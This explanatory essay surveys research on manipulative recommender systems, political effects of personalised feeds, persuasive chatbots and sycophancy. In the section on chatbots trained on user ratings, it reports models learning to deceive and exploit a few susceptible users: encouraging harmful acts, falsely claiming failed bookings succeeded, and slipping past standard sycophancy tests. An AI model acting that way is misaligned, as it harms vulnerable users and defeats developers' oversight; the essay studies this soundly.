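The system learned to work in three stages. With a left-wing user, it spent about the first quarter of the session recommending centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed where the user stood. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although the user seldom clicked on them. In the second half it recommended left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whose preferences it could not shift, mostly got what they already liked. The system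 followed the same three stages with types of user it had not been trained on.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude strategy that recommends articles at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It did about as well. This worries them because training kept producing the manipulative strategy even though a harmless one was nearly as good. Encouragingly, it also suggests that a company could sometimes give up manipulation and lose little, though the 30% loss in the other simulation suggests the opposite. How much a company gains from manipulation evidently depends on what the researchers assume about people.

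### Chatbots that learn whom to manipulate

The same kind of incentive applies to chatbots trained on users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The models had already had safety training. In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. The chatbot began encouraging them within a few rounds of training.

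Most real users wouldn't reward that, so the researchers made only 2% of the users susceptible. The chatbot learned to encourage those 2% and kept giving everyone else sensible advice. It identified the susceptible users from background information in each conversation, which implied, for example, that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The result also held when the researchers replaced these hints with less obvious ones.

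This would be hard for a developer to notice. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, presumably because the test questions didn't contain the cues that set off the bad behaviour. Filtering out bad conversations during training helped in some scenarios and backfired in others. In one, a chatbot whose ticket-booking tool kept failing learned to say that the booking had gone through. When another AI model screened out such lies, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

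Most of this isn't preference shift, though. The therapy conversations were only one exchange long, and the chatbot was rewarded for indulging a wish the user already had. A scenario closer to preference shift involved users who asked for advice because they weren't sure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more of them went ahead. The simulated users then enjoyed it and gave higher ratings, an assumption the researchers admit is unrealistic. These behaviours emerged when the chatbot was trained to plan only one or two exchanges ahead. The researchers also tried up to ten, but the training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. So the experiments are good evidence that ratings can teach a chatbot to exploit particular people, but weaker evidence that a chatbot would slowly create new wants in them.

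### Evidence from a real platform

All the evidence so far comes from mathematics or simulated users. Carroll and colleagues (2022) wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Experiments to measure it are hard to justify because they would involve trying to manipulate people. Williams and colleagues cite a study with human evaluators in which training language models on people's ratings led the models to mislead people about factual and coding questions, but that study concerned beliefs about particular answers, not tastes.

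*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a field experiment from a 2022 campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling people it was late and they should go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave these videos a small boost in the ranking for a random 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

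The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have liked. The reminders produced new data about those people, and the system responded by showing them more celebrity entertainment. On this reading, the system detected an existing taste rather than creating one.

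That may well be right, but viewing records alone can't easily settle it. If Marta watches two stray quitting clips and then many more, she may always have been interested in the subject, or the clips may have made her interested. Her record would look the same either way. Ashton and Franklin describe this as a general problem in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022). When a recommender gets better at predicting people, it may have learned about them, they may have changed on their own, or it may have led them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

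The experiment shows that a real system can adapt in a way that works against a campaign's stated purpose, and keep doing so after the campaign ends. It doesn't show a system giving up engagement now to make users more profitable later. The evidence for that part of the theory still comes from simulations.

The theoretical paper *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who react to what a recommender shows them and are also influenced by their friends. Under some conditions, these users prefer a recommender that adapts to their reactions over one that follows a fixed policy, even though they consume less with the adaptive one. A company that judged the two by consumption alone might choose the one its users like less.

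### Which changes are legitimate?

If the quitting clips in Marta's example were clips about jazz, the numbers would be the same, yet many people would be glad of an app that got them into jazz. Carroll and colleagues (2024) likewise point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure as Bob's can make the influence seem welcome. So designers can't tell from the reward figures alone whether a change is legitimate, and they need some further standard.

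The natural-shift baseline compares Marta's tastes with those she would have developed without the system. Nobody can observe those tastes, and a random feed is an odd substitute, because very few people would otherwise spend their evenings watching random clips. The baseline is also a good standard only if people develop well when left alone. Even without an app, Marta might have become bitter about her job by having lunch with bitter colleagues. And a maths tutor or a therapy chatbot is meant to change people in ways that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

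One rule for an AI system is to favour a user's earlier preferences over later ones. Suppose a woman with health problems tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Favouring her earlier self seems reasonable here, since she foresaw this moment. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, under the same rule it should keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. The rule can also push people away from their earlier preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant pushes him into it, and he finds that he hates the life. Judged by his original ambition, the assistant should keep him writing.

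One possible standard is **whether the person's later self approves**. People often judge an experience better afterwards, and many are grateful for changes they resisted at the time. But a system can meet this standard by changing the person who judges it. The assistant could calm the woman's worries about her health until she was happy with burgers, and her later self would approve. The more thoroughly a system changes someone, the better it does by this measure. According to Carroll and colleagues, the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this standard, because people rate the answer after reading it.

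Carroll and colleagues consider a rule that requires all these selves to agree. A system may act only if the result would be at least as good as if it had done nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. This rule is safe, but in many situations it allows the system only to do nothing.

**What people want their preferences to become.** Ashton and Franklin argue that the other standards leave out meta-preferences, or preferences about preferences, which include Frankfurt's second-order desires. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a recipe app that gradually changed his taste would help him. People also have preferences about how they change. Marta might be happy to lose interest in cooking because she had read something or talked to her sister, but not because an app had replaced cooking clips with others that held her attention longer.

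Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film classifications warn people what is in a film. It could also show users what it has inferred about them and ask whether they agree. For example, if someone has been watching 1970s musicals, it could ask whether she really likes them before recommending more.

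This seems the best of the standards, because one person may welcome a change that another would not want. But it is hard to apply. To ask for consent, the system would first have to predict how an item will change someone, which is the same difficult estimation problem as before. Someone who has never had a taste may not know whether she wants it. And as Ashton and Franklin admit, a system could change the meta-preferences too. If months of clips left Marta feeling that an interest in cooking was childish, she might gladly agree to lose it.

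Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to deal with this by combining several requirements. They criticise the rule that all selves must agree as too cautious, since every system people use changes them somehow. They propose that a system try to improve its user's wellbeing within limits on how it may change her. It must not create too much conflict between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values, or shift her preferences and beliefs too far. She must also be able to endorse the whole course of events at the end.

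The limits on influence matter most here, because a manipulative system could satisfy the other two requirements. When Marta scrolls at one in the morning and is annoyed with herself for it, her wants conflict. An app could end the conflict by helping her stop or by getting her to stop minding, and afterwards she might endorse either. Only a limit on how far the app may change her would rule out the second. Kanwal and Tran offer a mathematical sketch but don't say how much change such a limit should allow. A strict limit would also prevent harmless changes, such as the app getting her interested in jazz.

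## Do personalised feeds change what people believe?

The best field experiments so far suggest that personalised feeds can shift people's political opinions slightly. On X, switching off the feed's algorithm didn't shift opinions back. Nearly all of this evidence concerns US politics, and it only weakly supports the most popular theory of what feeds do to people.

### The filter-bubble hypothesis

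Eli Pariser's 2011 book popularised the term "filter bubble" for the idea that a feed gradually surrounds each user with content she already agrees with. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe this as a loop, in which engaging with posts that match a user's politics brings her more of them. In such a loop, Marta would see fewer and fewer posts from supporters of the library plan and become surer that the council is corrupt.

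If the hypothesis is right, people should see more from their own side in a ranked feed than in an unranked one, and this should make their views more extreme or make them more hostile to the other side. Researchers call that hostility affective polarisation and usually measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The hypothesis also implies that people would become less polarised if they saw less from sources they agree with. *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* (Garcia, 2023) describes this as an often-proposed remedy.

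### Switching the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram

Around the 2020 US election, academics and researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tested these ideas. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting users to keep their ranked feeds or switch to chronological ones, which put the newest posts first. The experiment ran from late September to late December. The Columbia Journalism Review reports a sample of more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram.

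Switching to a chronological feed made a big difference to what people saw. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that on Facebook the chronological feed contained 15% more political content and 43% less uncivil content. Content from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%. People also spent about a fifth less time on the platform. Some of them spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*), so they partly swapped one personalised feed for another.

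The researchers had predicted that a chronological feed would reduce polarisation, but after three months the two groups didn't differ significantly in affective polarisation, issue polarisation or political knowledge.

A companion experiment tested the filter bubble more directly. The researchers reduced how much people saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third, and none of eight measures of political attitudes changed.

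The project also showed how one-sided Facebook feeds were to begin with. The median user got 50% of her content from like-minded sources and 15% from the other side. Only about one user in five got more than three-quarters from her own side. Most of the one-sidedness came from whom people had chosen to befriend and follow, but ranking added to it. Like-minded sources supplied 54% of the ranked feed and 48% of the chronological one. The chronological feed also contained slightly less from the other side, and more from sources in the middle.

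Critics have questioned how far these results apply to other feeds and other years. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ranked feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24%. The control group therefore saw less from untrustworthy sources than usual, so comparisons with it may understate the ordinary feed's effects. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, adds that the experiment took place before Instagram moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in 2021, so the Instagram feed it tested was quite unlike Marta's video app.

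Another concern is that Meta paid for the project, although the academics took no money from it and had the final say over what they wrote. Michael Wagner, a professor who spent more than 500 hours observing the project, discussed it with Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but called it "independence by permission". The academics couldn't hold the raw data on individual users, and Meta wouldn't let them invent new kinds of feed to test. Meta's researchers also suggested first finishing the papers they expected to show the smallest effects, though those papers were also the quickest to finish. This gives little reason to doubt the numbers, but it means Meta influenced which questions the academics could study and which results came out first.

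A more basic problem is that nearly everyone in the study had already used ranked feeds for years. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares the study to asking long-time users of the language app Duolingo to stop for a week. Their fluency would barely drop, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Scientists call it hysteresis when removing a cause doesn't reverse its effect. If researchers only switch an algorithm off, they can't tell whether it never had an effect or had one that lasted.

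### Switching it on at X

To separate those possibilities, researchers need people who aren't already using the algorithm. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed ("For you") and a chronological feed of accounts they followed ("Following"), and about a quarter of the people in one study had chosen the chronological feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice of feeds to run two experiments at once, without X's help.

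The polling firm YouGov recruited active US users that July. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the chronological or the algorithmic feed, regardless of which they had used before, and paid them a small sum to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. For each starting feed, the researchers could compare people who switched to the other feed with people who stayed on the feed they started with.

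The table shows the main results. The 95% intervals give the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Attitude | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithm | Effect of switching on (95% interval) | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 points (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 points |
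| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 points |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 points |
| Combined index of political attitudes | | | +0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 standard deviations |

Switching the algorithm on moved people in a conservative direction on all three attitudes. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is small, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. But seven weeks is a short time, and a change of that size across millions of users could matter in a close election.

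Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes. That half of the study had 3,759 participants, about three times as many as the other half, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the result.

People changed some of their opinions about current events, but neither switch changed which party they identified with or how they felt about the other party. The effects seem to have been mainly on Republicans and independents, with little effect on Democrats, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

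After seven weeks, the people who had switched to the algorithm also held views similar to those of people who had used it all along. Among the long-time users who stayed on it, 41.0% lacked a positive view of Zelensky and 43.3% shared the Republican priorities. This would fit with the algorithm having most of its effect within weeks. But the two groups were different kinds of people, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

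### What the algorithm showed people

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The algorithmic feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed. It also contained about 20% more conservative posts and about 3% more liberal posts.

Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' algorithmic feeds and 5.4% in their chronological ones. The filter-bubble hypothesis predicts the opposite, because it holds that algorithms show people more of what they agree with. Posts by activists fit the hypothesis better, since the algorithm favoured activists from each user's own side. Overall, though, it shifted everyone's feed towards conservative posts.

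That direction may not reflect a political aim. Walter Quattrociocchi, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm was amplifying whatever got the most engagement, which happened to be more conservative content at that time and place. In another country it might push people the other way.

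### Why switching it off might change nothing

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is which accounts people follow. Among people who started on the chronological feed and let the researchers see whom they followed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The algorithm had shown people unfamiliar accounts, and some of them followed those accounts. In the other half of the study, people who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed kept following the accounts they already had.

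A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so these choices about whom to follow still affect what people see there. The researchers checked what people's chronological feeds would contain at the end of the study. For those who had spent seven weeks on the algorithm, these feeds had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than for those who had never switched. Relatively few people supplied this data, so the figure is rough. The same mechanism could explain why Meta's experiment found no change in attitudes, and why quitting Facebook has had political effects in some studies.

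This account is plausible, but the study doesn't prove it. Only 1,206 people started on the chronological feed, so the estimates are imprecise. The effect on views of the Trump investigations could be under one percentage point or over ten. The researchers inferred that the effect lasts by comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds before the study began, rather than by switching the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same people.

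People on the chronological feed were a little older, more often white and more likely to have a degree than those on the algorithmic feed. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but researchers can't adjust for traits they haven't measured, such as the desire for autonomy or control that Gauthier and colleagues mention. Someone who turns off an algorithm because she hates being steered may also react differently when a researcher turns it back on. If so, part of the asymmetry comes from differences between the people who chose each feed.

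The study also covers only X, over one summer, less than a year after Elon Musk bought the platform. X may have changed its algorithm since then, or during the experiment, without telling anyone.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

X's algorithm changes many things about a feed at once. Piccardi and colleagues changed only how much political hostility people saw. They suspected that feeds polarise people more by showing them hostile content than by showing them content they agree with.

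An experiment published in *Science* in 2025 studied 1,256 people who used X in a web browser during the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including contempt for the other party and support for political violence, and flagged any post with at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts far down some people's feeds and added extra flagged posts to other people's. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

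People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group on the 100-degree scale. People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees cooler. The researchers estimate that each change equals about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, but the results are more credible because the effects were similar in size and in opposite directions, as expected from the theory. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, though this didn't show up in the survey afterwards.

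About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X. This makes the results easier to trust, since people who don't know what researchers are testing can't easily give the answers they think the researchers want. It also raises a concern about feeds, because a company could make the same change without most users noticing.

A larger experiment tested whether such effects last. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. Each person got either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives, such as ranking constructive posts higher or adding news from reliable sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own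 party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees.

That is a tiny effect. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, enough to give a fair chance that at least one would pass the usual significance threshold by luck. But all five alternatives had an effect in the same direction, and its size was similar to what Piccardi and colleagues found, so the effect is probably real. Most of the other outcomes didn't change, including wellbeing, empathy across party lines and support for partisan violence. Even the people who got extra news didn't know significantly more about the news afterwards.

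Six months of altered feeds did not have a visibly larger effect than one week in the shorter experiment. This is weak evidence against the common worry that the small influences of feeds steadily add up, because the two teams changed different things. Stray and colleagues also couldn't alter what people saw on their phones, where most scrolling happens.

### Leaving a feed may not undo what it did

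The X experiment weakens the common defence that anyone who dislikes a personalised feed can turn it off. Suppose Marta decides that an app has too much influence on her and switches to its chronological setting. She still follows the accounts the algorithm introduced her to and has whatever opinions she picked up from them. She may now trust her feed more, since she chose every account in it herself, but it gives her less of an outside perspective than she thinks because the algorithm influenced those choices.

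A lasting effect on someone's beliefs threatens their autonomy only if the influence bypassed their reasoning. Duolingo users keep their French after they delete the app, and this doesn't make them less autonomous. If Marta changed her mind about the council because the feed led her to good evidence, her new opinion should last after she stops using the feed.

The X data don't show whether participants saw arguments about Ukraine that they found convincing on reflection or absorbed an attitude by seeing it repeated. The algorithm showed them far fewer posts from news organisations, which makes it harder to believe that they had simply become better informed.

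The asymmetry also makes defaults more important. When the X study began, three-quarters of its participants were using the algorithmic feed, which is X's default. If much of a feed's influence comes early and then stays, letting people turn the feed off later protects them only weakly. Most users also have no record of their earlier opinions to compare with their present ones.

### Years, friends and the capacity to judge

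None of these experiments lasted longer than about six months, while many people have used feeds for over a decade. Short studies can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and put on weight, so a researcher who studied only those two weeks might conclude that smoking is good for people.

The experiments also compare individuals, but some of the effects of feeds may spread from person to person. In an earlier Facebook experiment, a message showing users which of their friends had voted produced about 60,000 extra votes among those who received it and another 280,000 through its influence on their friends. If feeds shape opinion in a similar way, a study that changes a few thousand people's feeds will miss most of the effect, because their friends' feeds stay the same. The influence can also reach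 the control group, which makes the two groups look more alike than they should. But effects that spread between people can cancel out as well as build up, so the true effect isn't necessarily large.

These experiments also covered little outside politics, and they didn't measure effects on people's ideas about careers, hobbies or how a home should look. Feeds might have more influence on those ideas, because people probably hold them less firmly than their political loyalties. Marta's main problem, for example, may be that her clips have put her off her job, and no question about Trump or Zelensky would detect that.

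The biggest gap in what the surveys show about autonomy is that they measured what people thought and felt, but hardly how well they could judge. A change of opinion doesn't show that someone has lost the ability to change it again when she learns something new. The surveys would also record no effect on someone who kept the same opinion for years while gradually losing the habit of questioning it. Tests of political knowledge come closest to measuring how well people judge, but a person can know who won a vote in Congress and still dismiss any evidence she dislikes. A better test would give people from both kinds of feed new evidence against a view they hold, such as minutes showing that the library's roof is failing, and count how many reconsider.

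## Are arguments tailored to the person more persuasive?

Tailoring a political argument to the person hearing it seems to make it only slightly more persuasive. In the largest test so far, tailoring added less than half a percentage point to an effect of about 8.5 points. But in most such tests, the chatbot had a few survey answers about each person and talked to them once. The chatbot Marta asks about her job may have access to months of her conversations.

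### The fear of an argument nobody can resist

Suppose a property company wants the library site and pays for a chatbot that argues for closing the library. An untailored version tells everyone that the building costs too much to heat. A tailored version tells Marta, who worries about living on her savings, that closing it would keep her council tax down. It tells her neighbour, who has small children, that the money saved could pay for a playground. People fear that a system with enough data could find the one argument each person can't resist.

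Political campaigns tried this long before chatbots, under the name microtargeting, but somebody had to write each version of the message.

Tailoring arguments makes them more persuasive only if people respond differently to the same argument. Suppose an argument about cost moves half of voters by 10 points and the other half by 8, while an argument about fairness moves the first half by 8 and the second by 10. Either argument alone would move voters by 9 points on average, and giving each person the more effective one would move them by 10, a gain of one point. If the figures were 14 and 4 instead, the gain would be five points. The danger of tailoring therefore depends largely on how much people differ in what persuades them.

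### What made chatbots more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

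The experiments tested three kinds of personalisation. The simplest gave the model the person's first rating and their written explanation of it. The other two also used nine facts about the person, such as age, gender and party, either to train the model or to train a second model that chose among its replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

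Most of the other changes they studied made more difference.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Persuasion training, leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's original training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Persuasion training, open-source models | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

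In the persuasion training shown in the table, the chatbot drafted at least 12 versions of each reply, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This made the open-source models much more persuasive. For the leading commercial models, the effect was only slightly larger than that of personalisation, so the contrast between training and personalisation is less sharp than the headline result suggests.

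### More claims, and more false ones

The changes that increased persuasion most also led the models to make more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each extra checkable claim in a conversation went with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and that differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions they tested. When they told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Moral reframing, or recasting an issue in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

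A later experiment on expert persuaders supports this explanation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers then coached the debaters and made an AI write at human length and speed, the AI's advantage disappeared.

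The extra claims were less reliable, though. Across the 2025 experiments, 81% of claims were accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to concentrate on facts. They also estimated that combining all the most persuasive options would move people by about 16 points, or 26 if they disagreed at the start, and that 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

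False claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it didn't become more persuasive. The errors look more like a side effect of producing so many claims. But the model didn't become significantly less persuasive either, which gives no sign that people noticed. (It's a weak test, because the instruction increased the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points.)

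In the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o on people's opinions remained after a month.

### Why other experiments seem to disagree

What Marta types gives even an untailored chatbot some information about her. The 0.43 points therefore measure the effect of adding more data to a conversation that is already somewhat personal, and tailoring might matter more in a single message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) examined this with about 3,700 Americans. GPT-4 tried to change views on immigration or on what teachers may discuss in class. The people it tried to persuade read a generic message, read one based on their own traits and beliefs, or had a short conversation with the model.

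Most versions moved people by 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message had no clear advantage over the generic one. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 points or more, so they would have missed a gain as small as 0.43 points. Argyle and colleagues found conversation no more persuasive than a single message, but in the larger study a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message. One possible reason is that the longer chats in the larger study had room for more facts.

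Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find a much larger benefit from tailoring. In their experiment, 900 Americans debated a social or political question online with another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, participants' odds of coming to agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a person who didn't have them. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents were no more persuasive with the facts than without them.

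The odds were about 49% higher for GPT-4 with personal data than for GPT-4 without them (1.81 divided by 1.22). The original paper called this difference statistically significant because of a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed in an *Author Correction*. The corrected interval runs from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase. GPT-4 with personal data still beat human debaters, but the experiment doesn't establish that the data were the reason.

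The experiment was also far smaller than the one by Hackenburg and colleagues, with only about 150 debates in each group. A more important difference may be that the researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't win by listing many facts. The choice of point matters more when a debater has room for only one, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that the data changed which issues GPT-4 raised. If this speculative explanation is right, tailoring helps most where messages are short, as in adverts.

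Some studies have also found positive results from matching messages to people's psychology instead of their age or party. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes four studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 people, in which personalised ChatGPT messages about subjects such as exercise and charity had more influence than generic ones. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites a similar but small advantage for political adverts matched to personality. These results are credible, but some of the outcomes in Matz's studies were ratings of how persuasive a message was, and people can rate a message highly without changing their minds.

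Tailoring can even make an argument less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether an invented city should follow its experts' advice on a flood-barrier budget. A chatbot then argued against the experts. For some people, it explained each point with analogies from their job or hobbies, and told them so. This made it less persuasive, unless it also used a warm tone. Everyone got the same arguments, and only the presentation was tailored. A system that chose different arguments for different people might do better.

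### What months of history might add

A chatbot with a memory knows more about its user than any of these experiments allowed. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that the system had made 95% of them without a direct command from the user. A system with months of notes on Marta might infer what she worries about and which arguments have worked on her before. She may also have come to trust it, and it could influence her without arguing, for example by flattering her.

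*Ψ-Bench* (2026) tested language models on simulated clients and found that models with access to a client's full profile were significantly more persuasive. But a simulated client may follow its profile more predictably than a real person would.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested chatbots with real memory, though for advice rather than political persuasion. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier sessions, another's had a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no information about them. Personalisation didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. People in every group became more willing to take the chatbot's advice over the five days, so familiarity seems to have mattered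 more than personalisation. People whose chatbot had a memory did accept slightly more of its *plausible* suggestions, but that comparison was exploratory and the study tested many outcomes, so the difference may be a fluke.

Five days is still short, and *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a longer period. The researchers built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks before the experiment began. They asked people who already used another chatbot to bring a summary of their preferences from it. Then, for eight weeks, the new chatbot covertly argued against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

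Those users' views moved by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks. Another group used an ordinary version for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the first effect would shift the result by about 1 percentage point and the second by about 21.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users never saw it mentioned. But even among users who had a persuasive conversation, the estimated effect was only 0.068, probably because a passing mention is much weaker than a full discussion. Users who trusted the chatbot changed their views more than others, but that difference could be due to chance.

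This is reassuring about a company that secretly instructs its chatbot to push one policy, but less so about Marta's job, which she raises herself and may discuss for an hour. Velez and colleagues didn't compare a chatbot that knew its users with one that didn't, so their experiment can't separate the effect of tailoring from that of repeated contact. To do that, researchers would have to switch off a familiar chatbot's memory for a random half of its users and compare how far it persuaded each half.

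### What a small tailoring effect means for autonomy

The small average gain is good evidence that knowing a few facts about a person isn't enough to find an argument she can't resist, but some people could still be much more vulnerable than others. An average gain of 0.43 points could mean 0.43 for everyone, or 21.5 points for one person in fifty and nothing for the rest. The second case is plausible, because the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to manipulate only the 2% of simulated users who would reward it.

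Chatbots are also very persuasive when they don't tailor their arguments, and Marta can't check 25 claims in nine minutes. If the sheer number of claims convinces her, a case full of errors would convince her just as well, and she isn't really responding to reasons, even though she feels that she is.

Personal data can also improve an argument. Suppose Marta's chatbot remembers that she has six months' savings and a year left on her lease, and points out that her savings would run out before the lease does. This gives her a reason she can check against her bank balance, although an advertiser could use the same facts to frighten her into buying a course. A list of 25 generic claims about burnout would use no personal data, but nine or ten of them would be wrong if they were only as accurate as the newer GPT-4o was when it concentrated on facts.

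## What do agreeable AI assistants do to their users' judgement?

People who discuss a quarrel with a flattering chatbot end up more certain that they were right than people who discuss it with a critical one. It is less clear whether ordinary assistants, nearly all of which flatter a little, make people's judgement worse than it would be without them. In one large experiment, a flattering assistant actually moved people away from what they had first wanted to do.

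### Why training on approval produces agreement

A chatbot trained on users' ratings will learn to flatter if people give higher ratings to replies that agree with them. Human raters do prefer agreement, but not strongly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human ratings that researchers use to train or compare chatbots. In one, the preferred reply was the more agreeable of the two in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. In another, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, and so agreeing was correct. A model could still learn from such cases that agreement is rewarded in general.

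Whether raters prefer agreeable replies also depends on who the raters are and what instructions they get. When users made wrong moral or interpersonal claims, voters on a public chatbot comparison website favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points, while annotators in a project designed to capture diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

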